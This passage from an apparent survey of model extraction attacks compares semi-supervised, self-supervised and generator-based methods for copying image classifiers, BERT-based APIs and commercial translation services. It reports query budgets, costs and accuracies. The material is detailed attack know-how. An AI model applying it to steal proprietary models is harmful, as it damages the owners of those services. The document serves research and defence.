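Compared with Knockoff Nets, MixMatch raised accuracy by 15 points for CIFAR-10, made almost no difference for SVHN and GTSRB, and lowered accuracy by 5 points for EuroSAT and 13 for MNIST. CIFAR-10 is the task most like ImageNet, so many of the surrogate's predictions for unqueried photographs could be right. But if an MNIST surrogate labels a photograph of a teapot "6", MixMatch sharpens that prediction and trains the surrogate on it. The surrogate then becomes more confident in the label, even though the photograph shows no digit and the victim never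 labeled it.

The mismatch hurts extraction even on CIFAR-10. MixMatch reached 71.3% accuracy with 30,000 ImageNet queries in one study and 88.0% with 250 queries from an in-distribution pool in another, though the two studies used different victims and surrogates.

### Learning features without guessing classes

Self-supervised methods, such as the rotation loss, avoid the false guesses because they never assign an unqueried image to a class. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) proposes training the surrogate's feature layers on the whole pool before the first query, either by reconstructing images or by contrastive learning. The attacker then queries the images with the highest entropy in one batch. Against a commercial service that recognizes sexually explicit images, this attack reached 95.1% agreement using about 1,800 queries and cost $2.16.

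Lee and colleagues ran the method on their five victims (see the row for self-supervised pre-training). It beat Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT but was about 20 points worse on MNIST and GTSRB. Features that suit photographs apparently don't always suit digits or traffic signs, and the attack has no later stage in which unqueried images could help.

SwiftThief continues contrastive learning throughout the attack. The attacker makes two altered copies of an unqueried image, and the surrogate turns each into a list of numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂. A small additional network *p* tries to predict one list from the other. Training reduces

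$$L_{\text{self}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_1\cdot p(z_2) + z_2\cdot p(z_1)\big)$$

averaged over the images, so that copies of the same picture receive similar features whatever the picture shows. A network could satisfy this by giving every image the same features. To prevent that, training treats *z*₁ and *z*₂ as constants and adjusts the surrogate only through the predictions.

SwiftThief also pulls together the features of different queried images if the victim gave them similar and confident answers. After each round of contrastive training, it trains the surrogate to match the victim's probabilities. The attacker then chooses new queries, at first by entropy and later by favoring images that resemble those in rarely predicted classes.

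Lee and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The accuracies are averages over the five victims:

| Parts in use | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.22% |
| Contrastive loss on queried images | 79.62% |
| Also contrastive loss on unqueried images | 85.46% |
| Also stronger regularization for rare classes | 86.76% |
| Also favoring rare classes when querying | 88.09% |

The unqueried images account for 5.8 of the 15.9 points SwiftThief gained, and better use of the victim's answers to the queried images accounts for 7.4. SwiftThief's advantage shrinks when the victim returns hard labels. In that setting, it reached 67.7% on CIFAR-10, about a point more than MixMatch.

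Unqueried data also helped when the victim distorted its probabilities to mislead the attacker, a defense that cannot affect images the attacker never sends. Knockoff Nets kept 82% of its accuracy on average, MixMatch 92% and SwiftThief 94%.

These gains might have been smaller against a better-trained baseline. In *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) reached 94.37% on a CIFAR-10 victim with 94.97% accuracy, using 100,000 ImageNet queries. They used a very high temperature and trained at low resolution first. Choosing ImageNet classes with names similar to the victim's classes added only 0.37 points compared with choosing classes at random. They used more than three times as many queries as Lee and colleagues, but the 56.1% for Knockoff Nets in the earlier table still looks like a weak baseline.

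Zhu and colleagues used unlabeled data only after training, once the surrogate began to receive real task images. For each class, their method collects the images that the surrogate classifies most confidently and resets the class's last-layer weights to match the features of those images. This raised accuracy by 0.02 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.52 points on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, both less than the variation between runs. A surrogate that is already within a point of the victim has little to gain from unlabeled images.

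### Commercial services and medical scans

Even data from the right domain may bring only a small gain. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023) reports attacks on commercial services that recognize facial expressions, using public collections of face photographs as the pool. Against Microsoft's service, MixMatch raised agreement by 1.1 to 1.4 points on average. Against Amazon's, it added 8.3 points with 256 queries and 2.7 with 2,048.

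The paper attributes the difference from Jagielski and colleagues' results partly to their use of a one-layer network on CIFAR-10. This seems to be a mistake, since the victim in their CIFAR-10 MixMatch experiment was a 28-layer convolutional network. The amount of unlabeled data may be a better explanation. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* describes pairing each batch of queried images with an equally large batch of unqueried images. If that was all the unlabeled data, a surrogate with 256 queries learned from only 256 additional faces, while the CIFAR-10 attacker with 250 queries had nearly 50,000 additional images.

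MixMatch also made the surrogate less useful for preparing adversarial examples. With 2,048 queries, it lowered the surrogate's agreement with Amazon's service on adversarial inputs from 18.6% to 15.7%. The paper suggests that blending images smooths the surrogate's class borders, so the surrogate misses the sharp turns in the victim's borders that adversarial examples exploit.

In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2025), the victim detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images and returns hard labels. The attacker's pool was also ultrasound images, but from a different source. It held 15,800 frames from 64 public videos, and the attacker could send 5,000 of them to the victim.

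QueryWise first trains an anchor model on the victim's answers, then trains the surrogate on both queried and unqueried frames. On the unqueried frames, the surrogate is trained to match the soft predictions of the anchor and of a teacher model, whose weights are a running average of the surrogate's own. QueryWise uses a frame only if the anchor is more than 95% confident about it. The anchor limits how much the surrogate can reinforce its own mistakes, and the teacher lets it improve on the anchor.

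| Surrogate and training | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, random queries | 66.39% | 71.31% |
| ResNet50, random queries, FixMatch | 65.57% | 66.39% |
| ResNet50, random queries, QueryWise | 71.31% | 74.59% |
| ResNet50, k-center queries | 71.31% | 68.85% |
| ResNet50, k-center queries, QueryWise | 72.95% | 80.33% |
| DeiT, random queries | 71.31% | 74.59% |
| DeiT, random queries, QueryWise | 77.05% | 77.05% |
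| *Victim* | *90.16%* | |

FixMatch, a later semi-supervised method that trains on the surrogate's high-confidence predictions, did not help. QueryWise improved all the surrogates, but the evidence is weak because the scores appear to come from a test set of only 122 images. For ResNet50 with random queries, the gain of 4.9 points would then amount to six images, and the loss with FixMatch would amount to one. QueryWise also uses the anchor's predictions on queried frames and corrects for unbalanced classes, so unlabeled data may not explain the whole improvement.

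The pool may also contain less information than its size suggests, because neighboring frames of a video are nearly identical. After the attacker has queried 5,000 frames from 64 videos, the other 10,800 probably add little new information. All the surrogates stayed at least 13 points below the victim. Raj and colleagues nevertheless found that combining k-center selection with QueryWise gave the closest copy. Jagielski and colleagues had expected active and semi-supervised learning to complement each other in this way.

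### Calculating the weights without a pool

Unlabeled data can make a surrogate more accurate, but random differences in training still keep it from matching the victim exactly. Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed a second attack, which calculates the victim's weights from constructed inputs. It works on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

As an input moves along a straight line, the raw scores of such a network change at a constant rate, except at kinks where a hidden unit switches on or off. The attacker queries points along random lines to find a kink for each unit. Measuring the change in slope there in every input direction gives the weights entering that unit, up to a common factor. The attacker uses further queries to determine the remaining signs and solves for the last layer by least squares.

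For MNIST victims with up to 50,000 parameters, the attack used up to about 600,000 queries, and the copies agreed with the victim on every test image. With 100,000 parameters and 1.2 million queries, agreement was 99.98%. CIFAR-10 networks of the same size gave the same results, because the attack doesn't depend on what the victim classifies.

In larger networks, occasional errors in the slopes caused wrong values elsewhere. Jagielski and colleagues corrected these by keeping the recovered first-layer weights and learning the remaining values from data, which raised agreement for one network from 80% to 99.75%. For victims with 400,000 parameters, agreement reached 99.31% with about 4.8 million queries.

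The attack needs raw scores in 64-bit precision and fails if the service perturbs its probabilities or returns only labels. Jagielski and colleagues could not extend it to deeper networks, where the attacker can't tell which layer a kink belongs to and small errors grow from one layer to the next.

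## Generated queries for an attacker without natural data

An attacker with no natural images has to generate every query. The simplest method is to fill each image with random pixel values, which takes almost no effort but usually fails. The alternative, which most papers call data-free extraction, is to train a generator during the attack.

### Why random noise usually fails

*MAZE* includes a test in which every pixel takes an independent random value between black and white. The surrogates reached 10.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 18.6% on GTSRB and 37.6% on Fashion-MNIST. Only the SVHN surrogate did fairly well, at 77.7%.

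Two images of random noise differ in almost every pixel but look much the same to a classifier, because random values average out over larger areas. The average brightness of an 8 by 8 patch typically differs from mid-gray by less than 4% of the full range. Noise therefore contains no large shapes, such as a dark wing against a bright sky, and the victim's outputs on noise don't show how it responds to such shapes. The victim may also put most noise images in a few classes, and balancing the classes, as Nayak and colleagues did, only partly solves the problem.

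### Training a generator to find disagreement

Truong and colleagues and *MAZE* use nearly the same idea. A generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *r* into an image *G*(*r*). The attacker trains the generator to make images on which victim and surrogate disagree, and trains the surrogate to agree with the victim on those images. With *L* as a measure of the difference between the victim's answer *v* and the surrogate's answer *s*, the objective is

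$$\min_{S}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[L\big(v(G(r)),\,s(G(r))\big)\Big]$$

The attack alternates between the two:

1. The attacker generates a batch of images, queries the victim and adjusts the generator to increase *L*.
2. The attacker generates new images, queries the victim and adjusts the surrogate to reduce *L*. Both papers do this five times for every generator step.
3. In *MAZE*, the attacker also retrains the surrogate on stored answers from earlier rounds. This needs no queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average, because the surrogate otherwise gets worse on images from early in the attack.

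Image generators normally learn to imitate a fixed set of pictures, but here the target keeps changing because the surrogate soon learns whatever the generator has found. The objective doesn't reward images for looking like photographs, and Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance between their generator's images and CIFAR-10.

The choice of *L* strongly affects the surrogate's accuracy. *MAZE* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output probabilities. When those probabilities nearly match, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining difference, so its slope shrinks toward zero and the generator has little to learn from. Truong and colleagues instead sum the absolute differences between logits, which they recover from the victim's probabilities. The slope of this sum does not shrink in the same way. With 20 million queries, their CIFAR-10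 surrogate reached 88.1% accuracy with the absolute difference and 76.7% with the divergence.

### Why the gradient costs so many queries

To adjust the generator, the attacker needs to know how *L* changes with each of the generator's weights θ. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}$$

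The attacker can compute the second factor exactly, because the generator is their own. The first depends on how the victim's answer changes with each pixel of the image *x*, which the attacker can only estimate by querying slightly altered images. Both papers use forward differences:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

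Here *d* is the number of pixel values (3,072 for CIFAR-10), ε is the step size (0.001) and each *u_i* is a random vector of length 1. Each image used to train the generator therefore takes *m* + 1 queries, compared with one for an image used to train the surrogate.

*MAZE* uses batches of 128 images and ten directions, so one round costs

$$128\times\big((10+1)+5\big) = 2{,}048$$

queries, of which only 640 (31%) train the surrogate directly. A budget of 30 million pays for about 14,600 rounds. Measuring the slope for each pixel value separately would take 3,073 queries per image and almost 394,000 per round, and the same budget would be gone after 76 rounds.

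Truong and colleagues found that estimating the gradient along a single random direction is enough. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, so each estimate is very poor. But the estimate always points toward more disagreement between the surrogate and the target model, and its errors tend to cancel out over many batches. When they flipped the estimate's sign at random half the time, the CIFAR-10 surrogate's accuracy never exceeded 20%. With one direction, 71% of the queries train the surrogate, and accuracy reached 85% after 10 million queries, compared with 20 million for ten directions.

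In *MAZE*, by contrast, using fewer than ten directions on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy. In a control experiment, giving the generator the victim's exact gradients improved accuracy by only 3.8% on average with budgets of 1.25 to 20 million queries, and made a negligible difference with 30 million. Poor gradient estimates thus reduce the attacker's accuracy only slightly, as long as the query budget is large enough.

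### Accuracy and query budgets

The table gives surrogate accuracy from *MAZE*. The last column is for a version of Knockoff Nets that queried with another dataset's training images (60,000 for MNIST and 50,000 for the others).

| Victim's task | Victim | Generator, 30 million queries | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.0% | 82.9% | 47.3% (MNIST) |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 94.3% | 92.8% (CIFAR-10) |
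| GTSRB | 97.4% | 88.3% | 89.9% (CIFAR-10) |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 89.9% | 82.6% (CIFAR-100) |

The generator did better on three of the four tasks, but it used at least 500 times as many queries. The CIFAR-10 comparison also depends on a weak baseline. Truong and colleagues reached 93.5% accuracy by querying a victim model with CIFAR-100 images, where the victim's own accuracy was 95.5%. Their generator did not match that result even with 30 million queries.

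Truong and colleagues' SVHN surrogate reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with the victim's 96.2%, using 2 million queries, or about 27 per training image. On CIFAR-10, their surrogate reached 88.1% with 20 million queries. That is 400 per training image, too many to be profitable even at the very low break-even price calculated earlier. Another 10 million queries raised accuracy to 89.9%.

Accuracy on harder tasks falls quickly as the query budget shrinks. *MAZE* reports the smallest tested budget at which the surrogate was at least 90% as accurate as the victim. This was 1.25 million queries for SVHN and 30 million for GTSRB and CIFAR-10. The next smaller budget was 20 million, so the CIFAR-10 surrogate must have scored below about 83% with that many queries. The paper states that 30 million queries were not enough for Fashion-MNIST, which contradicts the 82.9% accuracy in its main results.

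A hundred natural images reduce these budgets considerably. In *MAZE-PD*, a variant in the same paper, the attacker has 100 random images from the victim's training set and trains a third network, called a critic, to tell them from generated ones. The generator must then produce images that both cause disagreement and get a high score from the critic. The number of queries needed to reach 90% of the victim's accuracy fell from 30 million to 1.25 million for GTSRB, where 100 images are about two per class, and from 30 million to 10 million for CIFAR-10. The generated images began to resemble traffic signs and cars. On CIFAR-10, Jacobian augmentation with the same number of seeds reached only 25.1% accuracy, though it used far fewer queries.

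### Other groups got much weaker copies

The published accuracies have been hard to reproduce. Truong and colleagues reimplemented *MAZE* from its description and got 91.1% on SVHN with 2 million queries, but only 45.6% on CIFAR-10 with 20 million. Zhu and colleagues then had a similar experience with the attack by Truong and colleagues. Their comparison covers several sources of queries against the same two ResNet-18 victims:

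| Attack | Source of queries | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | generator, estimated gradients | 20 million | 40.6% | 7.3% |
| IDEAL | generator, no estimated gradients | 250,000–300,000 | 65.2% | 19.1% |
| CloudLeak | altered public images | 500,000 | 87.7% | 53.9% |
| Marich | selected ImageNet images | 100,000 | 90.7% | 69.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | ImageNet images with similar class names | 100,000 | 94.4% | 72.3% |
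| *Victim's own accuracy* | | | *95.0%* | *77.3%* |

IDEAL trains its generator using only the surrogate's predictions, so the attacker needs no queries to estimate gradients. It did better than the attack by Truong and colleagues with about one eightieth of the queries, but both failed on CIFAR-100. All the attacks that started from natural images did far better.

Zhu and colleagues had an interest in showing their method at its best, and 40.6% is less than half of the 88.1% that Truong and colleagues reported for the same budget. Training settings probably explain the difference. Truong and colleagues warn that accuracy may be sensitive to these settings and that their query counts leave out the queries used for tuning. An attacker without natural images also has no realistic data to tune on. The 88.1% is therefore better read as the accuracy the method can reach when someone has already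 found good settings.

### When the victim returns only labels

Forward differences depend on small changes in the victim's probabilities. If a victim that returns only hard labels labels an image "cat", it will almost certainly return the same label after a step of 0.001, so the attacker learns nothing about the slope. Only an image right next to a class border would get a different label, and the formula would then divide a sudden jump by a tiny step, giving an enormous value. *MAZE* suggests returning only labels as a defense, but adds that an attacker might still estimate gradients with methods designed for labels.

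Hong, Huang and Chen (2022), in *MEGA*, avoid the problem by training the generator through the surrogate, whose gradients the attacker can compute. They also change the generator's goal. Instead of looking for disagreement, they train it to raise the surrogate's confidence in whichever class already ranks first:

$$L_G = -\log\,\max_k\, s_k\big(G(r)\big)$$

The attacker starts with a fixed set of random vectors. In each round, the generator turns them into images, and the attacker queries the victim to label them. The attacker then trains the surrogate on these labels until its loss stops falling and adjusts the generator for the next round, both without further queries.

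Hong and colleagues compared this with DaST, an earlier attack that also works with labels. DaST trains its generator to cause disagreement but treats the victim's answer as a constant, so it too needs no gradient from the victim.

| Victim's task | Victim | DaST, hard labels | *MEGA*, hard labels | *MEGA*, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 68.7% | 89.4% | 90.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.2% | 33.1% | 52.0% | 48.9% |

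The hard-label surrogates reached these scores after 340,000 queries on MNIST and 480,000 on Fashion-MNIST. Soft labels made little difference, perhaps because only the surrogate's training uses them. Hong and colleagues ran Truong and colleagues' published code with soft labels and got 63.1% on MNIST and 15.9% on Fashion-MNIST, another sign that the disagreement method is sensitive to its setup.

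DaST's accuracy rose and fell throughout training, and the table reports its peak. Hong and colleagues point out that a real attacker could not identify that peak without natural images to test on. *MEGA* improved more steadily, so its scores are more realistic for an attacker who has to decide when to stop training.

Natural images are still much more efficient. With 500 natural digits, Juuti and colleagues' surrogate agreed with its MNIST victim 93% of the time, though their measure and victim were different. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that small surrogates trained on synthetic images reach low accuracy on CIFAR-10.

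The generator's goal may be a weakness, because making the victim confident does not by itself bring the queries close to the task. Hong and colleagues reason that images that produce confidence should be good queries because a well-trained victim is confident about real images, but Shafran and colleagues found that victims can be just as confident about random ones. The loss also has no term for variety, so a generator could satisfy it with images from only a few classes.

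### Generators trained on public images

An attacker can also train the generator on public images before the attack, so that its images have realistic shapes and textures from the start. Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Ripper*, combine such a generator with an evolutionary search. To make one training image, the attacker does the following:

1. Pick a class at random, for instance "deer", and draw 30 random vectors.
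2. Turn the vectors into images, query the victim with them and measure how far each answer is from 100% deer.
3. Keep the ten best vectors and replace the other 20 with copies of those ten, altered by random noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times, or stop once the best image is close enough to the goal.

The attacker trains the surrogate on the best images and the victim's soft labels. The generator stays unchanged, so the attack needs no gradients from the victim. Bărbălău and colleagues aimed to maximize accuracy regardless of the number of queries, and they report no total. Their settings imply up to roughly 200 queries per training image, or about 10 million for 50,000 images.

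Their main test used a CIFAR-10 victim with 82.5% accuracy. The public images came from CIFAR-100, without the classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. Each column gives the number of CIFAR-100 classes in the public set:

| Attack | 90 classes | 40 classes | 10 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 74.5% | 65.7% | 46.6% | 36.4% |
| Black-Box Ripper | 79.0% | 76.5% | 77.9% | 69.9% |

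Knockoff Nets lost 38 points as the public set shrank, and Black-Box Ripper lost 9. Several things change from left to right in the table, so the smaller loss is not clear evidence that the search makes an attacker almost independent of the public images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the public set falls from 45,000 images to 3,000. Knockoff Nets can query only with those images, while a generator can make as many new ones as the attacker wants. Bărbălău and colleagues also note that the smaller sets contain classes less like those of CIFAR-10. They used one type of generator for the two larger sets and another for the two smaller ones, which may be why ten classes gave a better surrogate than 40.

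A test on Fashion-MNIST measured the effects of the generator and the search separately. The victim was 94.2% accurate, and the public images came from CIFAR-10. Knockoff Nets reached 82.9%. Random images from a generator trained on the same public set gave 87.6%, and adding the search raised this to 90.0%, so about two thirds of the improvement over Knockoff Nets came from the generator alone. With a weaker type of generator, random images gave only 78.3%, and the search raised this to 86.1%. The search seems to help most when the generator's random images suit the task badly.

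### What a pre-trained generator brings with it

Bărbălău and colleagues also used two generators that other researchers had trained. One makes images of celebrity faces and the other makes images of cats and dogs. They used them against a victim model that recognizes ten species of monkey with 77.4% accuracy.

| Generator | Random images | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 57.3% | 69.4% |
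| Cats and dogs | 65.0% | 71.6% |

Cats and dogs were a better starting point than faces, but the search removed most of the difference. The resulting images often looked nothing like monkeys. For the common squirrel monkey, which the dataset often shows in trees, the search produced a cat surrounded by leaves and branches, and the victim model assigned it to that species with 99.37% confidence. For the bald uakari, which has a red face, the search turned a dog's snout into a red stain, and the confidence was 99.98%. Bărbălău and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of convolutional networks to recognize objects by texture. Such images evidently still carry enough information to train a fairly good surrogate.

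An attacker who downloads one of these generators may have no photographs, but the generator's weights contain what it learned from a large set of them, including how fur, eyes and backgrounds look. The attack is therefore "data-free" only in the sense that the attacker needs no photographs of their own. The term fits *MAZE* and the attack by Truong and colleagues much better, because their generators learn only from the victim's answers.

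The distinction matters even more for a text-to-image generator, which can make a picture of a deer from the class name alone or from a few example pictures. It was trained on a huge collection of captioned images that very probably includes deer. For common subjects, its output may be closer to the task than a random sample of ImageNet. The attacker should then need a query budget more like the one for public images than the 20 million queries needed with an untrained generator. This advantage is less certain for retinal scans or rare bird species, because the training collection may contain few examples and the generator may get wrong the small details the victim uses to distinguish the classes.

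## Query text for language models

An attacker can find natural queries more easily for a language model than for an image classifier, because encyclopedias, parliamentary records and web pages supply text on almost any subject. Random inputs are also more useful against language models, because a word, unlike a pixel, has meaning by itself. For example, a classifier of film reviews can respond to "terrible" even in a nonsensical sequence of words.

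The answers can be much longer too, because a generative model returns a whole passage, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the attacker sends query *x* and receives tokens *y*₁ to *y_T*, training the surrogate reduces

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log s\big(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

where *s* is the surrogate's probability for the victim's next token, given the query and the tokens before it. Every token acts as a hard label, with the whole vocabulary as the classes. An answer of 300 tokens gives the attacker 300 labels for one query, although they all concern the subject of that query.

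### Random words and Wikipedia sentences

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tested how little the queries have to resemble the task. Both victim and surrogate started from the same public pre-trained weights, those of the language model BERT-large. There were four tasks:

- **SST2:** decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
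- **MNLI:** judge whether one sentence follows from another.
- **SQuAD:** answer a question by picking out words from a paragraph.
- **BoolQ:** answer a yes-or-no question about a paragraph.

One attacker queried with random words from a Wikipedia vocabulary. Another used real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs, but for SST2 and MNLI it replaced the rarer words with random common ones, so many of these sentences also made little sense. For tasks with two texts, the attackers used simple rules to build the second text from the first.

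The attacker sent as many queries as the victim had training examples. Krishna and colleagues used Google's prices to estimate the cost, which was roughly a tenth of a cent per query for the two largest sets. SQuAD results are F1 scores, which measure how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct one.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Victim | Random words | Wikipedia | Agreement, Wikipedia |
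|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | | 72.7% | 84.7% |

The BoolQ surrogate's accuracy makes it look stronger than it is, because always giving the more common answer already scores 62.1%. The victim beats that baseline by 14.0 points, while the surrogate with 9,427 queries beats it by only 4.7. Using fifty times as many queries raised the surrogate's margin to 10.6 points.

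Krishna and colleagues also trained models on a tenth of each real dataset, using the true labels. The results show how much it helps to train on text from the task itself.

| Training data | SST2 | MNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text, a tenth of the dataset | 90.4% | 81.9% | 84.1 |
| Wikipedia, same number of queries | 89.6% | 68.0% | 72.4 |
| Random words, same number of queries | 75.9% | 59.1% | 60.6 |
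| Wikipedia, 100 times as many queries | 91.4% | 79.3% | 89.4 |
| Random words, 100 times as many queries | 90.1% | 77.6% | 85.8 |

Wikipedia sentences worked almost as well as film reviews for SST2, but for MNLI, 3.9 million Wikipedia queries produced a worse model than 39,000 real pairs. The two MNLI sets also differed in their labels, because the real pairs came with true labels while the victim labeled the Wikipedia queries. But when Shafran and colleagues' attacker had the victim label about 39,000 real pairs, the resulting model was as accurate as the one trained on 392,702 Wikipedia queries.

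### Why comparing two texts is harder

Individual words often reveal sentiment, but no single word reveals whether one sentence follows from another. A simplified model shows how much this matters. Suppose the sentiment victim adds up a weight β for every word in the input:

$$z(x) = \sum_{w\in x}\beta_w$$

If the vocabulary has 10,000 words, the attacker has 10,000 weights to learn. If each of the 67,349 queries has 20 random words, each word appears about 135 times on average.

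Now suppose a victim compares each word of the first text *a* with each word of the second text *b*:

$$z(a,b) = \sum_{u\in a}\sum_{w\in b}\beta_{uw}$$

A model with one weight for every pair of words, one from each text, would have 100 million weights. In 392,702 queries made of two independent 20-word texts, each pair appears only 1.6 times on average. BERT doesn't compute its answers this way, and its pre-training already relates many words to each other. Still, random texts seldom contain the relations that the task depends on.

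Krishna and colleagues got around this by making the two texts overlap. They tried several ways of deriving MNLI's second sentence and measured the surrogate's accuracy:

| Second sentence | First sentence of random words | First sentence from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn independently | 54.6% | 52.0% |
| Same words in a different order | 66.6% | 56.1% |
| One word replaced | 76.7% | 72.8% |
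| Three words replaced | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Four words replaced | 77.7% | 76.5% |

The victim model almost never predicted that one sentence followed from the other when the two had nothing in common, but it usually did when they shared all their words. Replacing a few words gave a more even mix of predictions, so part of the improvement comes from class balance, as in the distillation experiments with images.

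The random words in this table came from MNLI's vocabulary, which may explain why they did better than Wikipedia sentences. Accuracy was 74.6% with random words from the full Wikipedia vocabulary and three replacements. For this victim model, using words from the task mattered at least as much as using real sentences.

For SQuAD, the attacker made up questions from words in the paragraph. Starting these questions with a word such as "what" and ending them with a question mark raised the surrogate's F1 by 4.4 points with Wikipedia paragraphs and 8.1 points with random ones.

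These rules require the attacker to know how the two texts relate in ordinary use. Krishna and colleagues also compared the rules by testing surrogates on real examples. An attacker with no task data could not make this comparison and might pick a worse rule, such as drawing the two sentences independently.

### How much of the victim the surrogate copied

The agreement scores alone don't show how much the surrogate learned from this particular victim. Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims on the same data with different random seeds and compared their answers. The table compares the agreement among these victims with the agreement between surrogate and victim, both measured in F1.

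| Test questions | Two independently trained victims | Victim and Wikipedia surrogate | Victim and random-word surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 90.4 | 86.6 | 78.1 |
| New Wikipedia queries | 53.0 | 59.2 | |
| New random-word queries | 41.2 | | 50.5 |

A second model trained on SQuAD agreed more closely with the victim than either surrogate did on real questions, but the surrogates agreed slightly more closely on meaningless queries, so they had learned some of the victim's peculiar responses to them. As in Stanton and colleagues' control with images, much of the agreement between surrogate and victim comes from learning the same task.

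Surrogates trained on the queries where the five victims agreed most were clearly better than surrogates trained on equally many random queries, especially with small query sets. Selection by committee, described earlier, instead queries inputs on which several surrogates disagree. When the input is nonsense, disagreement may only mean that the answer is arbitrary. An attacker does not have five victims, and Krishna and colleagues left for later work the question of whether agreement among surrogates would work as well.

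Human annotators could not make much sense of the queries that worked well for extraction. When all five victim models gave the same answer to a meaningless question, the annotators gave that answer only 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 77% of the time for the correct answers to real SQuAD questions.

Pre-training made these queries much more effective. Krishna and colleagues also trained QANet, a smaller network, from scratch on the SQuAD victim's answers. It scored 70.3 F1 with real questions, 54.0 with Wikipedia queries and 43.2 with random words. The BERT surrogate lost far less, scoring 86.1 with Wikipedia queries and 79.1 with random words. QANet also has a different architecture, so pre-training may not explain the whole difference.

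Meaningless queries succeed partly because the victim model must always pick an answer. Krishna and colleagues trained a victim that could decline to answer, using a version of SQuAD in which a third of the questions have no answer. It returned "unanswerable" for 97.2% of random-word queries and 78.6% of Wikipedia queries. On real questions that do have an answer, a surrogate trained on the random-word queries scored only 26.6 F1, compared with 67.6 for one trained on the Wikipedia queries and 82.1 for the victim.

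### Copying a translator

A translation system returns a sentence for every query, so the attacker can use any text in the source language. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, first tested this on German-to-English victim models that they had trained on transcripts of TED talks. The attacker queried with either the victim's training sentences or sentences from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings.

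Quality is a translation's BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many short word sequences the translation shares with a reference translation. Similarity is the BLEU score between the surrogate's outputs and the victim's. The Europarl attacker sent three times as many queries.

| Queries | Surrogate's architecture | BLEU, TED talks | BLEU, news | Similarity to victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
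| Training sentences | same as victim | 34.4 | 19.9 | 69.7 |
| Europarl | same as victim | 33.9 | 19.3 | 67.7 |
| Training sentences | different | 34.2 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| Europarl | different | 33.8 | 18.9 | 63.2 |
| *Victim* | | *34.6* | *19.8* | |

Wallace and colleagues found that querying with parliamentary speeches from Europarl instead of TED talks lowered the surrogate's BLEU score by only half a point, although the surrogate learned more slowly and needed more queries. Both sources are grammatical German, so the test covers a much smaller mismatch than random words would.

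Two victims trained on the same data from different random starting points had a similarity of 62.1. The surrogate with different queries and a different architecture scored barely above that, even though its translations were nearly as good as the victim's. The difference would matter only to an attacker who needs a close copy of the victim rather than just good translations.

Wallace and colleagues then copied three commercial English-to-German translation services by querying them with about 4.5 million English sentences from a public translation dataset. On news, Google, Bing and Systran scored 32.0, 32.9 and 27.8 BLEU, and their copies scored 31.5, 32.4 and 27.6. On TED talks, the copies fell further behind, by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

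The same approach worked for Nepali, which has far less public translation data. A copy of Google's Nepali-to-English system, built using about two million sentences from web pages and 100,000 from Wikipedia, scored 22.0 BLEU, compared with 22.1 for Google's system and 15.1 for the best public system. The attacker needed only Nepali sentences, which are much easier to find than ones with English translations.

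Cost estimates for translation queries vary widely. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the data for copying an English-to-German model could cost as little as $10. Krishna and colleagues estimated $2,000 for a million queries of 100 characters. At that rate, 4.5 million such queries would cost $9,000. The two estimates must assume very different prices.

### Which image results apply to text

Several findings from image models also hold for these text models. Queries close to the task are more efficient, unrelated natural data can still work if there is enough of it, and shared pre-training makes unrelated data more effective. The main exception is random inputs, which usually fail on images, although queries made of random words worked well for copying the sentiment classifier.

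With Wikipedia queries, the loss from hard labels was only 0.1 points for SST2, 0.7 for MNLI and 0.8 for BoolQ. These tasks have two or three classes, so the small losses do not contradict the large ones for victim image models with 200 or more classes. A text classifier with hundreds of classes might be just as hard to copy from labels alone as those image models.

One text result fits the view of the victim as a source of ordinary labels, and another conflicts with it. When QANet was trained on real SQuAD questions, it scored almost the same with the victim's answers (70.3 F1) as with the true answers (70.6 F1). In translation, however, a surrogate learned faster from the victim's output than from human translations of the same sentences. Wallace and colleagues suggest that machine translations are simpler and so easier to learn from.

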